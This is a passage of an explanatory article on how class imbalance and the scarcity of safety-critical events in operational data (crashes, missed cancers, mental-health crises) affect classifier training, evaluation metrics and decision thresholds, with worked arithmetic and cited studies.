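# Rare safety-critical events in unbalanced datasets and their effect on AI safety

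## What is an unbalanced dataset, and why is it a safety matter?

An unbalanced dataset is a collection of labelled examples in which one category has far fewer members than another. This is called class imbalance, with the larger category known as the majority class and the smaller one as the minority class. It is very common. In the examples from Google's *Datasets*, a tutorial for programmers, fraud may account for fewer than one in a thousand credit-card purchases, and patients with a rare virus for fewer than one in ten thousand records in a medical dataset.

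Imbalance becomes a safety matter when the minority class consists of safety-critical events, which are situations where a wrong output can lead to serious harm, such as a crash, a missed cancer or an ignored threat. A model that learns from records of ordinary operation then has the fewest examples of the cases where its mistakes do the most damage. In a low-stakes task, such as predicting which customers will return their shoes, imbalance is only a nuisance.

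The usual measure is the imbalance ratio, the number of majority examples divided by the number of minority examples. If 87% of the patients in a dataset survived for a long time and 13% for a short time, the ratio is 87/13, or about 6.7. With more than two classes, *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, divides the size of the largest class by the size of the smallest.

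The ratio is a property of the dataset, and an engineer can change it in minutes by deleting rows. The base rate is the share of cases in actual use that are the event of interest. The ratio stops matching the base rate when someone rebalances the training data, or when the base rate changes after training, which is one form of distribution shift.

### Learning from an average

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Developers train it on examples labeled with the correct category. For each example, the model outputs a probability, such as a 3% chance that a stretch of driving contains a hazard. A formula called the loss converts the distance between that probability and the true label into a penalty. The training software averages the penalties over many examples, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average, and repeats this many thousands of times.

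Suppose a fraction q of the training examples belong to the minority class. The average then splits into two parts:

average loss = (1 − q) × (mean loss on majority examples) + q × (mean loss on minority examples)

If q is 0.0001, or one example in ten thousand, the mean loss on the minority could fall by a full point and the total would fall by only 0.0001. A drop of about 0.0001 in the mean loss on the majority has the same effect. So if an adjustment would make the model much better at spotting hazards but very slightly worse at ordinary traffic, training may well move the model in the opposite direction. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones.

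A model could avoid this trade-off and reduce both terms together if hazards looked nothing like ordinary traffic. The small weight on the second term would then do less harm. *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings* (2025) attributes poor results to more than the class ratio, with overlap between classes and small, separate groups of examples within a class making them worse. Driving hazards often have both features, because the seconds before a crash can look much like ordinary driving and crashes do not much resemble one another.

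### A hundred hazards in a million

If 100 of 1,000,000 driving windows, each a few seconds of recording, contain a hazard, the imbalance ratio is 9,999 to 1. If the windows are also a fair sample of driving, the base rate is 0.01%. A model that always outputs "safe" misses every hazard but is right about the other 999,900 windows. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are correct, is therefore 99.99%, and this combination of high accuracy and no hazard detection is called the accuracy paradox.

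Now take a detector that catches 99 of the 100 hazards and also raises an alarm, wrongly, in 1% of the safe windows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real events that the model detects, here 99 out of 100, or 99%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe windows that set off an alarm, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real events, here 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%. The detector's accuracy is 99.00%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would reject it and keep the model that never raises an alarm.

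Precision is the number that takes people by surprise, because it depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half hazards, 50% at a base rate of 1%, and about 9% at a base rate of 0.1%. To reach 50% precision on the million windows while keeping recall at 99%, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

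A base rate this low is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company acknowledged that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, and compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Counting the alarms raised by the detector above would put the share of such messages at about 1%, a hundred times too high.

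Weather forecasters encountered the accuracy paradox long before classifiers existed. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts for eighteen regions east of the Rocky Mountains. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, lists 2,803 of his forecasts, 100 of them for a tornado. Of these, 28 were right and 72 were false alarms, and he missed another 23 tornadoes. His accuracy was 96.6%, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley's forecasts, with 55% recall and 28% precision, were surely more useful to a farmer than no warnings at all. The imbalance ratio in his data was only 54 to 1.

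Most classifiers output a probability rather than a direct "alarm" or "safe", so someone has to choose the decision threshold, the probability above which the system raises an alarm or acts. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also produces more false alarms. A single model's recall and precision therefore depend on the threshold, and researchers plot them across thresholds as a curve.

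Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 2% of the windows to which it gives a 2% chance of a hazard contain one. Calibration has limited value by itself, because a model that gave every window in the example a probability of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell one window from another. It matters because a threshold based on the consequences of missed hazards and false alarms only makes sense if the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

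### Rare classes and rare scenarios

This arithmetic assumes that somebody has labelled the hazards. A rare class has its own label but few examples, so it can be found by counting. A rare scenario is an uncommon combination of conditions that may have no label, such as a pedestrian behind a lorry at night in fog. The dataset may contain plenty of pedestrians and lorries and a fair number of night scenes, so the class counts will look adequate even though the combination is rare.

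A combination of uncommon conditions is much rarer than any one of them. In nuScenes, a well-known collection of driving recordings, 88% of scenes take place by day, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), so 12% take place at night. Suppose that 1% of scenes have fog, 1% have a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry, and these conditions are independent of each other and of the time of day. Night, fog and the pedestrian would then occur together in 12 scenes out of a million.

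In 2018, for example, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies, the perception system switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the car braked late. People, bicycles and dark roads are common, but a person walking a bicycle across a dark road is much less common, and counting object classes would not have shown whether the training data contained any such cases.

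Finding such scenarios takes deliberate work. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, searched its driving logs for difficult situations using hand-written rules and a language model that can interpret images. The search kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of these, which left roughly 0.03% of the original distance.

In medicine this problem is called hidden stratification. A dataset contains subsets of cases that nobody has recognised, and the model does badly on some of them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) shows, under a mathematical model of how such data arise, that a classifier trained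 to minimise average loss can do arbitrarily badly on an underrepresented subclass.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, searched for these subsets without labels. They took a classifier trained to separate malignant skin lesions from benign ones and used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups by visual features and the classifier's own outputs. One group held 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the classifier was right on only 5% of them. Because only 17 of the lesions were malignant, nearly all of the errors must have been benign lesions classified as malignant. The group made up about 1% of the 68,496 test images, so an almost total failure there lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. On chest X-rays, the same method revealed groups with accuracy under 60%, while most groups were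 near 90%. Splitting the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal groups with accuracy that low.

### What safety adds

Many owners of commercial datasets cope with imbalance, but one difference in safety is how much harm a miss can do. Suppose a missed hazard does M times as much harm as a false alarm. Over the million windows, measured in units of the harm from one false alarm, the model that never raises an alarm does 100M of harm, while the detector does M + 9,999. The detector therefore does less harm whenever M exceeds 101, despite its 1% precision. If a crash does a thousand times as much harm as needless braking, the detector is clearly the better choice.

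The same reasoning gives the decision threshold. If the probability p is calibrated and an alarm averts the harm, raising one is worthwhile when p × M is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above 1/(M + 1). The familiar threshold of 50% is correct only when M is 1, meaning the two kinds of error are equally bad. When M is 1,000, the system should raise an alarm whenever p is above about 0.1%.

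The imbalance is also much greater in safety-critical data. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) notes that surveys typically label a dataset severely imbalanced when the ratio is at least 50 to 1 or 100 to 1. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) puts the ratio at around 100 to 1 in most existing image studies and perhaps a million to 1 for safety-critical driving scenarios. Evidence that a method works at 100 to 1 doesn't show whether it works at a million to 1.

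The accuracy required of the system also matters. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a contrast drawn by George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, between machine-learning researchers, who may be content with 95% or 97% accuracy, and safety engineers, who would like an error rate of one in a billion. In the driving example, the permanently silent model easily meets a 97% target, and only a target stricter than 99.99% would rule it out.

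A developer can't simply lower the threshold until the detector misses nothing, because false alarms also do harm. In a car, a false alarm may cause sudden braking with another vehicle close behind, and Liu and Feng warn that too many would make a driverless car over-conservative. The detector above produces about 101 false alarms for each real hazard, and few people monitoring it would still be paying attention when a real one came. The US Army stopped Finley's tornado forecasts in 1887. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, the reason the general in charge gave was a belief that predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes themselves.

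### The families of remedy

Resampling changes the class proportions of the training set by dropping, copying or synthesising examples. Reweighting leaves the data unchanged and makes errors on some examples count for more in the training loss. Group-robust training aims to improve performance on the subgroup where the model does worst, rather than average performance. Threshold adjustment keeps the trained model and changes the probability at which it acts. Targeted collection gathers data on rare scenarios and near misses, which are events that almost caused harm. Simulation creates events that are too rare or too dangerous to record, either in a conventional simulator or, as *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes, with generative models that developers steer towards hazardous situations.

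## Why are safety-critical events scarce in operational data?

Operational data are the records that ordinary use leaves behind, such as driving logs, patient files and chat histories. The number of labelled safety-critical events in them is a product of several factors:

labelled events = dangers that arise × share that nobody averts × share that the equipment records × share that people report, label and release

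Suppose a fleet of cars runs into 1,000 situations that would each end in a crash unless the driver intervened. If drivers avert 90% of the crashes, recorders capture 80% of the rest, and reviewers find and label half of those, the dataset contains 40 labeled crashes. Driving more miles increases the number of dangerous situations but doesn't change these three percentages.

### Rates across sectors

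Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*, sort datasets into four levels of rarity by the percentage of events in them. R1 covers 0–1%, R2 1–5%, R3 5–10% and R4 anything above 10%. Of the datasets they reviewed whose events are rare in nature, about 41% belong to R1.

For driving, much of the evidence comes from SHRP 2, a US research programme that fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers in six states. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* reports that they drove about 35 million miles. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in 5,512,900 trip files. Deaths are far rarer than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.26 US road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023.

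Companies that test self-driving cars in California also report disengagements, which the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes as incidents in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The developer Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Waymo averaged 29,945 miles between disengagements in 2020, according to Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). The two figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies because different teams report different things, as Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) warned.

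IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Its director general, Willie Walsh, told Connecting Travel that there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. Cancer in breast screening is much more common than accidents in aviation. Screening typically finds it in about five to ten of every thousand women, depending on their ages and the programme.

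OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Some users belong to both groups. OpenAI has not published the corresponding shares of conversations.

| Event | Rate per million | Rarity r | Source |
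|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer found at screening | 5,000–10,000 women | 2.0–2.3 | Typical range |
| Nuro disengagement, 2025 | 1,550 miles | 2.8 | Consumer Watchdog |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent, ChatGPT | 1,500 weekly users | 2.8 | OpenAI |
| Possible psychosis or mania, ChatGPT | 700 weekly users | 3.2 | OpenAI |
| Near-crash, SHRP 2 | 491 trips | 3.3 | *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* |
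| Crash, SHRP 2 | 281 trips | 3.6 | *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* |
| Possible psychosis or mania, ChatGPT | 100 messages | 4.0 | OpenAI |
| Airline accident, 2025 | 1.32 flights | 5.9 | IATA |
| Fatal airline accident, 2021–2025 | 0.18 flights | 6.7 | Connecting Travel |
| US road death, 2023 | 0.0126 miles | 7.9 | Li and colleagues |

The four levels are too coarse for safety work, because every row falls in R1 even though the first rate is several hundred thousand times the last. The r column uses a finer measure from Liu and Feng, the negative base-10 logarithm of the event's share of the data. An event has an r of 2 if it makes up one example in a hundred, and an r of 6 if it makes up one in a million.

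These values depend on what counts as one example. SHRP 2's crashes occurred on 0.028% of trips, but a model that detects danger has to classify a few seconds of driving at a time. The study recorded more than a million hours, or at least 720 million five-second windows. If each crash occupies one window, crashes make up about two windows in a million, which gives an r of 5.7 and an imbalance ratio of nearly half a million to one. That is not far from the million to one that Liu and Feng gave for safety-critical driving.

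### Mature systems avoid harm

The simplest reason for the scarcity is that serious harm is rare, because engineers, regulators and operators have spent decades preventing it. Airlines had an average of 44 accidents a year between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, collecting data on 1,000 accidents would take about 23 years, and by then the early ones would involve aircraft and procedures that airlines no longer used.

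Counts this small are also noisy. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists 42 accidents in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 51 in 2025. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, a yearly count near 50 will typically differ from its average by about 7 (the square root of 50) by chance. Neither year-to-year change is good evidence that flying became safer or more dangerous.

Liu and Feng point out that a safer system gives developers fewer events to learn from. Halving a car's crash rate doubles the average distance it travels between crashes.

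Even a very large study can miss the worst events entirely. At the 2023 US fatality rate, the 35 million miles of driving in SHRP 2 would involve 0.44 deaths on average, so the study could easily have recorded none. Li and colleagues describe the crashes it recorded as mostly minor.

### Interventions hide the outcome

A safety driver who takes the wheel prevents any crash that was about to happen, so nobody can tell whether the car would have crashed. Some of Nuro's 244 disengagements may have prevented a collision, while in others the car might have coped by itself. If the developer labels them all as safe because nothing was hit, the model learns to treat dangerous situations as harmless. Labelling them all as dangerous trains it to raise alarms in situations the car could have handled.

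Safety-critical events can be scarce in medical records because doctors prevent many of them. Suppose 1,000 patients show early signs of a serious infection, and 300 would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors recognise and successfully treat 250 of those 300, the hospital's records will contain only 50 deteriorations, a rate of 5% instead of 30%.

The 250 missing cases are also the ones with the clearest signs, because those signs prompted the doctors to act. In the records, patients with clear signs recover and those with faint signs deteriorate. A model trained to predict the outcome without data on who was treated could associate the clearest warning signs with low risk. If the hospital then used the model's predictions to decide whom to treat, it would withhold treatment from the patients who most needed it.

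### Recorders fail in the crash

Some safety-critical events are missing from operational data because they destroy the equipment that records them. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026, most of them working on cars or other safety-critical AI. One, a product owner who works with vehicle fleet data, explained that this happens in the most severe crashes. A team could study 10,000 crashes, believe that it understood crashes, and still be "lacking the 10% most important crashes, which is 95% of the fatal accidents".

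Those percentages are one practitioner's estimate. If they are right, the dataset would keep 90% of all crashes but only 5% of the fatal ones, so the share of recorded crashes that are fatal would be 5/90, or one eighteenth, of the true share. For example, if 1% of all crashes were fatal, only about 0.06% of recorded crashes would be.

The dataset would contain detailed records of nine-tenths of all crashes, and nothing in those records would show that the rest were missing. To notice the gap, an engineer would need to compare the dataset with an outside count, such as official records of road deaths.

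### Events go unreported, unlabelled or unreleased

Li and colleagues cite an estimate that police reports miss 30–40% of minor or non-injury crashes. These omissions make recorded crashes look more severe than crashes in general, the opposite of the bias caused by destroyed recorders. Police reports also can't fully replace the lost recordings, because they give basic facts such as time and place but not the second-by-second movements that a driving model needs.

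A recorded event is of little use until someone finds it. The SHRP 2 team ran a dozen algorithms over the trip files to flag possible crashes and near-crashes, which people then checked. The algorithm that looked for sudden slowing had the highest percentage of valid hits. If a driver narrowly missed a cyclist without braking or swerving, the event might set off none of the algorithms, and the trip would stay in the dataset as ordinary driving.

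The totals depend heavily on this search. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* gives more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes for the same study, about two and a half times as many near-crashes as the earlier count. Both accounts cover more than 30 million miles, so the most likely explanation is a different search or a different definition of a near-crash. Shyalika and colleagues observe more generally that defining an event narrowly can be enough to make it rare.

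There may be too few people to find and label safety-critical events. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing content. Experts can also disagree about labels. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether its model's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

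Some developers use a model to check the labels. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that his or her team trains a first model, runs it over all the data and sends back for correction any sequence with an unusually high loss. This finds mistakes on a scale human reviewers could not match. But the checking model learned from the same kind of labels, so it may miss errors it never learned to recognise. A correctly labelled crash can also have a high loss because the model has seen so few crashes, so reviewers must tell unusual events from faulty labels.

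Finally, an organisation may have good records that it cannot use or share. One interviewee who works on language models said their team accepts only text with a permissive licence or an explicit contract and leaves out anything whose legal status is unclear. Other interviewees, particularly those in the car industry, cared more about whether their data were representative than about privacy law.

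Privacy limits data most when the events themselves are private, such as mental-health crises. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, published tests of how 77 versions of AI models respond to people in such crises. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised insights into how real people use their chatbots for support, which it used to make the tests more realistic, but the roughly 50,000 conversations in the evaluation were with simulated users. In driving, Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles disclosures that a California regulator publishes, notes that the fields for severe injuries and deaths are heavily redacted.

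### Danger lies in combinations

Many dangerous situations combine conditions that are each fairly common. Li and colleagues give the example of a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. None of the three has to be extreme, so a search for extreme values of any single measurement could miss the combination.

Suppose the road is slippery in 5% of driving windows, visibility is poor in 4%, and a driver brakes late in 0.1%. If the three conditions are independent, multiplying their frequencies, as with the pedestrian in fog at night, gives

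0.05 × 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.000002

or two windows in a million.

The conditions are not independent, though. Rain makes roads slippery and also reduces visibility, and a driver who sees a hazard late will brake late. The correct formula uses the frequency of each condition given the ones before it:

P(slippery, poor visibility, late braking) = P(slippery) × P(poor visibility, given slippery) × P(late braking, given both)

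If roads are slippery in 5% of windows, visibility is poor in 40% of those, and drivers brake late in 0.5% of the windows with both conditions, then all three occur together in 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.005 of windows, or 100 in a million. Assuming the three were independent would have made this estimate fifty times too low.

Multiplying the frequencies of two conditions can also overestimate how often they occur together. Heavy snow keeps most cyclists at home, so cyclists in heavy snow are rarer than the product of the two frequencies suggests. To find out how often a combination occurs, a developer therefore has to count it directly or measure how the conditions depend on one another. According to Li and colleagues, simulators almost always vary their physical parameters independently. As a result, some dangerous combinations occur at rates that are neither realistic nor under the developer's control.

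The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Even if every combination were equally common, a dataset of a million windows would lack most of them.

In conversations with a chatbot, the messages that together indicate a risk can be spread over time. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request may look ordinary by itself but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. Labelling messages one at a time would miss such a case. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier safety-relevant context, for use when a serious concern arises. With these and related updates, safe responses in its tests of long conversations improved by 50% in suicide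 and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The tests focused on difficult cases, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary use.

### What more data would cure

Shyalika and colleagues distinguish absolute rarity, meaning few examples in total, from relative rarity, meaning few examples compared with the other classes. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes absolute rarity if the events happen and the system records them. For example, Waymo drives enough to navigate one-in-a-million events every week, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

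ChatGPT conversations contain even more examples. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. If the October estimates still held, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million had conversations indicating possible suicidal planning or intent. The difficulty here is finding the cases, labelling them correctly and getting permission to use them.

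Collecting more data under the same conditions does not make dangerous examples a larger share of the dataset, because ordinary examples increase in proportion. A fleet that drives ten times as far will record about ten times as many crashes, but the imbalance ratio will stay the same, and so will the rare class's small weight in the average loss.

Collecting more data does not show what would have happened without an intervention, either. Ten times as many hospital records would contain ten times as many patients whose symptoms look harmless because treatment worked. It helps to record who intervened, when and why, and then estimate the outcome without the intervention. For a car, a developer can rerun the scene in a simulator without the safety driver's intervention. Waymo warns that replaying the recording is not enough, because the recorded traffic does not react to anything the car does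 differently. The simulator has to model those reactions, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that model.

When crashes destroy recorders, the fleet needs recorders that survive the impact or send their data elsewhere beforehand. A larger fleet with the same equipment would lose data from the same share of severe crashes. Better reporting would help with unreported events and more reviewers with unlabelled ones, while collecting more raw data may only add to the review backlog. Where the law or a company's privacy rules block access to records, researchers need an access agreement or a substitute such as simulated conversations.

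More data helps capture combinations of conditions only up to a point. Common combinations appear first, but each additional condition makes a combination rarer. If a combination occurs on average once in 500,000 windows, and the danger also requires an independent condition that holds 1% of the time, the dangerous case occurs on average once in 50 million windows. Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road and uses simulation to look for some of the rarest.

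## Why does a model learn so little from rare events?

Even if a company records and correctly labels every safety-critical event its cars encounter, its model may learn little from them. At one event per million examples, the events have almost no weight in the average loss, and they appear at very uneven intervals during training.

The training software does not go through the whole dataset before each adjustment, because that would take too long. It draws a random batch of examples and adjusts the model to do better on those. With 1,024 examples in a batch, the chance that a batch contains any event is

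1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,024 ≈ 0.00102

or about one batch in 977. Between one event and the next, the model typically goes through nearly a thousand adjustments based on ordinary driving alone. When an event does turn up, it makes up 1/1,024 of its batch, which is 977 times its true share of the data. The influence of the events is therefore zero almost all the time and far too strong on rare occasions. It averages out to the right value, but only over a great many batches.

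### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity" and give it a mathematical form. For each adjustable number in a model, the gradient measures how much the objective (here, the loss) changes when that number goes up slightly. The software needs the gradient averaged over all the data, μ, but has only an estimate from a batch of n examples. If Y is the gradient for one example, then

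ordinary estimate = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n

Now split all possible examples into normal events, A, and rare but critical events, B, which make up a share ρ of the data. A second estimate replaces the gradient of every normal example with zero but still divides by n:

B-only estimate = (sum of Y over the examples in B) / n

Write E for an average over all the data, 1_A for a marker that equals 1 on normal examples and 0 on the rest, and 1_B for the matching marker on rare ones. The theorem assumes that the gradients of normal examples average out to zero, or E[Y × 1_A] = 0. It has three parts:

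1. Both estimates are correct on average.
2. The variance of the ordinary estimate is at least as large as that of the B-only estimate.
3. The variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/ρ times as large, if squared gradients are also the same size on average in B as in the data as a whole.

The first part holds because removing terms that average zero leaves the average unchanged. The other two use the fact that a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. For a single example,

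ordinary variance = E[Y²] − μ²

B-only variance = E[Y² × 1_B] − μ²

Squares are never negative, so leaving some of them out cannot raise the total, which proves the second part. For the third, the extra assumption means that E[Y² × 1_B] = ρE[Y²]. Because ρ is at most 1,

B-only variance = ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρE[Y²] − ρμ² = ρ × ordinary variance

Dividing by ρ gives the result. A batch of n examples reduces both variances by a factor of n, so their ratio stays the same. If ρ is one in a million, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance of the other.

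Liu and Feng seem to be mistaken when they conclude, in the 2024 journal version, that the variance grows exponentially with rarity. They write the factor as 10^r, where r is the logarithmic measure of rarity, and reason that rarity should hardly affect the B-only estimate. But that estimate still divides by all n examples, nearly all of which count as zero. By the derivation above, its variance is at most ρE[Y²], which shrinks as events become rarer, so the ratio can reach a million without any growth in the ordinary variance.

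The signal shrinks as events become rarer. Suppose that normal examples have a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability and that every event has a gradient of +1. With one event per million examples, the mean gradient μ is only 0.000001, while the ordinary variance per example is about 1. To reduce the typical error to a tenth of μ, the ordinary estimate would need about 10¹⁴ examples, and the B-only estimate would need about 10⁸, of which 100 would be events. With one event per thousand, they would need about 10⁸ and 10⁵ examples. Making events a thousand times rarer therefore multiplies the data needed by a million for the ordinary estimate and by a thousand for the B-only estimate. The 2022 preprint comes closer to this point when it notes that the signal-to-noise ratio, μ² divided by the variance, becomes very small.

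### When the assumptions hold

Liu and Feng's main example is a model that controls the traffic around a driverless car in a simulator and learns to create dangerous situations for it. Such a model learns little from uneventful driving, so it is reasonable to assume that the average gradient on normal data is zero. Liu and Feng add that the average need not be exactly zero, as long as normal data contribute far less than the events do. This condition is strict, because the events' contribution is multiplied by the event rate, ρ. At one event per million examples, the average gradient on normal examples would have to be well under a millionth of the average on events.

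An ordinary hazard classifier does not meet that condition. The simplest possible one has a single adjustable number and assigns every driving window the same probability p of being a hazard. Under the usual loss, the gradient is p for a safe window and p − 1 for a hazard. If an untrained model starts at p = 0.5, safe windows contribute about 0.5 to the average gradient and hazards contribute −0.0000005, so the safe windows contribute a million times more.

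The condition also fails at the end of training, when p equals ρ. Safe windows then contribute (1 − ρ) × ρ to the gradient and hazards contribute −(1 − ρ) × ρ, so the two cancel even though neither is zero. Larger models behave similarly. Training settles where the total gradient is zero, so the contributions from normal examples and events must either cancel or both be zero.

The other assumption, about squared gradients, is most plausible early in training. Liu and Feng argue that a new network's gradients depend mainly on its random starting values, and in the one-number classifier the squared gradient starts at 0.25 for both hazard and safe windows. By the end of training, it is close to 1 for hazards and about 10⁻¹² for safe windows. Nearly all the variance then comes from the hazards, so leaving out the safe windows barely reduces it. If squared gradients are k times as large among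 events as in the whole dataset, the factor in the theorem falls from 1/ρ to 1/(kρ). If k is 10,000, a factor of a million falls to 100.

The million-fold figure is therefore best read as a result about tasks where a model learns nothing from normal data. A classifier trained only on hazards could reach zero loss by answering "hazard" every time. It needs safe windows to learn what distinguishes hazards and how common they are. Even for driving, Liu and Feng would include near misses in B alongside crashes, so that the model can also learn from successful avoidance.

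### The number of events sets the precision

Statisticians have worked out how much normal data a simpler model needs. Logistic regression predicts the probability of an event from one or more measurements. With a single measurement x, such as the speed at which a car is closing on the one in front, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx))

where α sets the baseline risk and β the effect of x. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, applied it to wars. Their dataset had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, of which only 1,042, or 0.34%, were at war.

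Each observation adds information about the parameters α and β in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of war. This quantity is 0.16 when p is 0.2, but only about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001. If the model has any predictive power, wars tend to have higher predicted probabilities, so each war adds far more information than a typical pair of countries at peace.

The number of events also limits how much information the whole dataset can provide. In a fitted logistic regression, the predicted probabilities p add up to the number of events, and p(1 − p) is never larger than p. The total of p(1 − p) for the war data therefore cannot exceed 1,042, however many peaceful pairs the researchers add. If α is the only unknown, its standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events, which is 0.22 for 20 events and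 0.022 for 2,000.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a general version. If events become an ever smaller share of a growing dataset while their number still rises, the errors in α and β shrink with the square root of the number of events, not of the total number of examples. Simulations with a true β of 1 gave these results:

| Examples | Average number of events | Typical error in β |
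|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.08 |

The last dataset is a thousand times larger than the first, but its error is only about three times smaller. Eight times as many events would reduce the error by about the same factor, since error shrinks with the square root of the number of events and the square root of 8 is about 2.8.

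Having few events also biases the estimates. King and Zeng showed that the predicted probability of a rare event tends to be too low, which is the more dangerous direction of error for a safety system. This happens because a small number of events is unlikely to include one with very faint warning signs, so the model treats too narrow a range of conditions as dangerous. In a simple case, the bias in α is about −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 20 events the bias is about −0.025, which makes the estimated odds about 2.5% too low and is small compared with the standard error of 0.22.

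Allison (2012) argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that 20 events are a problem whether the dataset has 1,000 cases or 100,000, while 2,000 events among 100,000 cases are plenty. With very few events, logistic regression can fail to produce an estimate. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) describes a simulated dataset of a million cases with only two events. The researchers drew 1,000 samples of the same size from it, with replacement, and 110 gave no estimate. About 14% of such samples would contain neither event by chance, which probably explains most of the failures.

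Normal examples carry so little information that developers can discard most of them if they correct the predicted probabilities afterwards. If the measurements have no effect on risk, Wang's formulas imply that keeping k normal examples per event multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/k, so keeping one doubles it and keeping five raises it by 20%. King and Zeng suggest that researchers who pay for each observation will seldom want more than about two to five non-events per event. In one of Wang's simulations, with about 400 events in 100,000 examples, keeping a tenth of the normal examples gave nearly the same precision as keeping them all, but keeping only as many normal examples as events lost a significant amount of precision.

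These results assume that one formula describes all the events. Wang conjectures that the conclusions hold for rare-event data in general but proves them only for logistic regression. A neural network must learn far more than two numbers, and its training can add further difficulties.

### When rare classes merge

One such difficulty appears in networks that distinguish several rare classes. The last layer of a deep classifier contains a vector, or list of numbers, for each class. The earlier layers turn the input into another vector, called its features, and the network predicts the class whose vector best matches them. When ten classes are equally common and training continues long enough, the class vectors spread as far apart as possible, with an angle of about 96 degrees between every pair.

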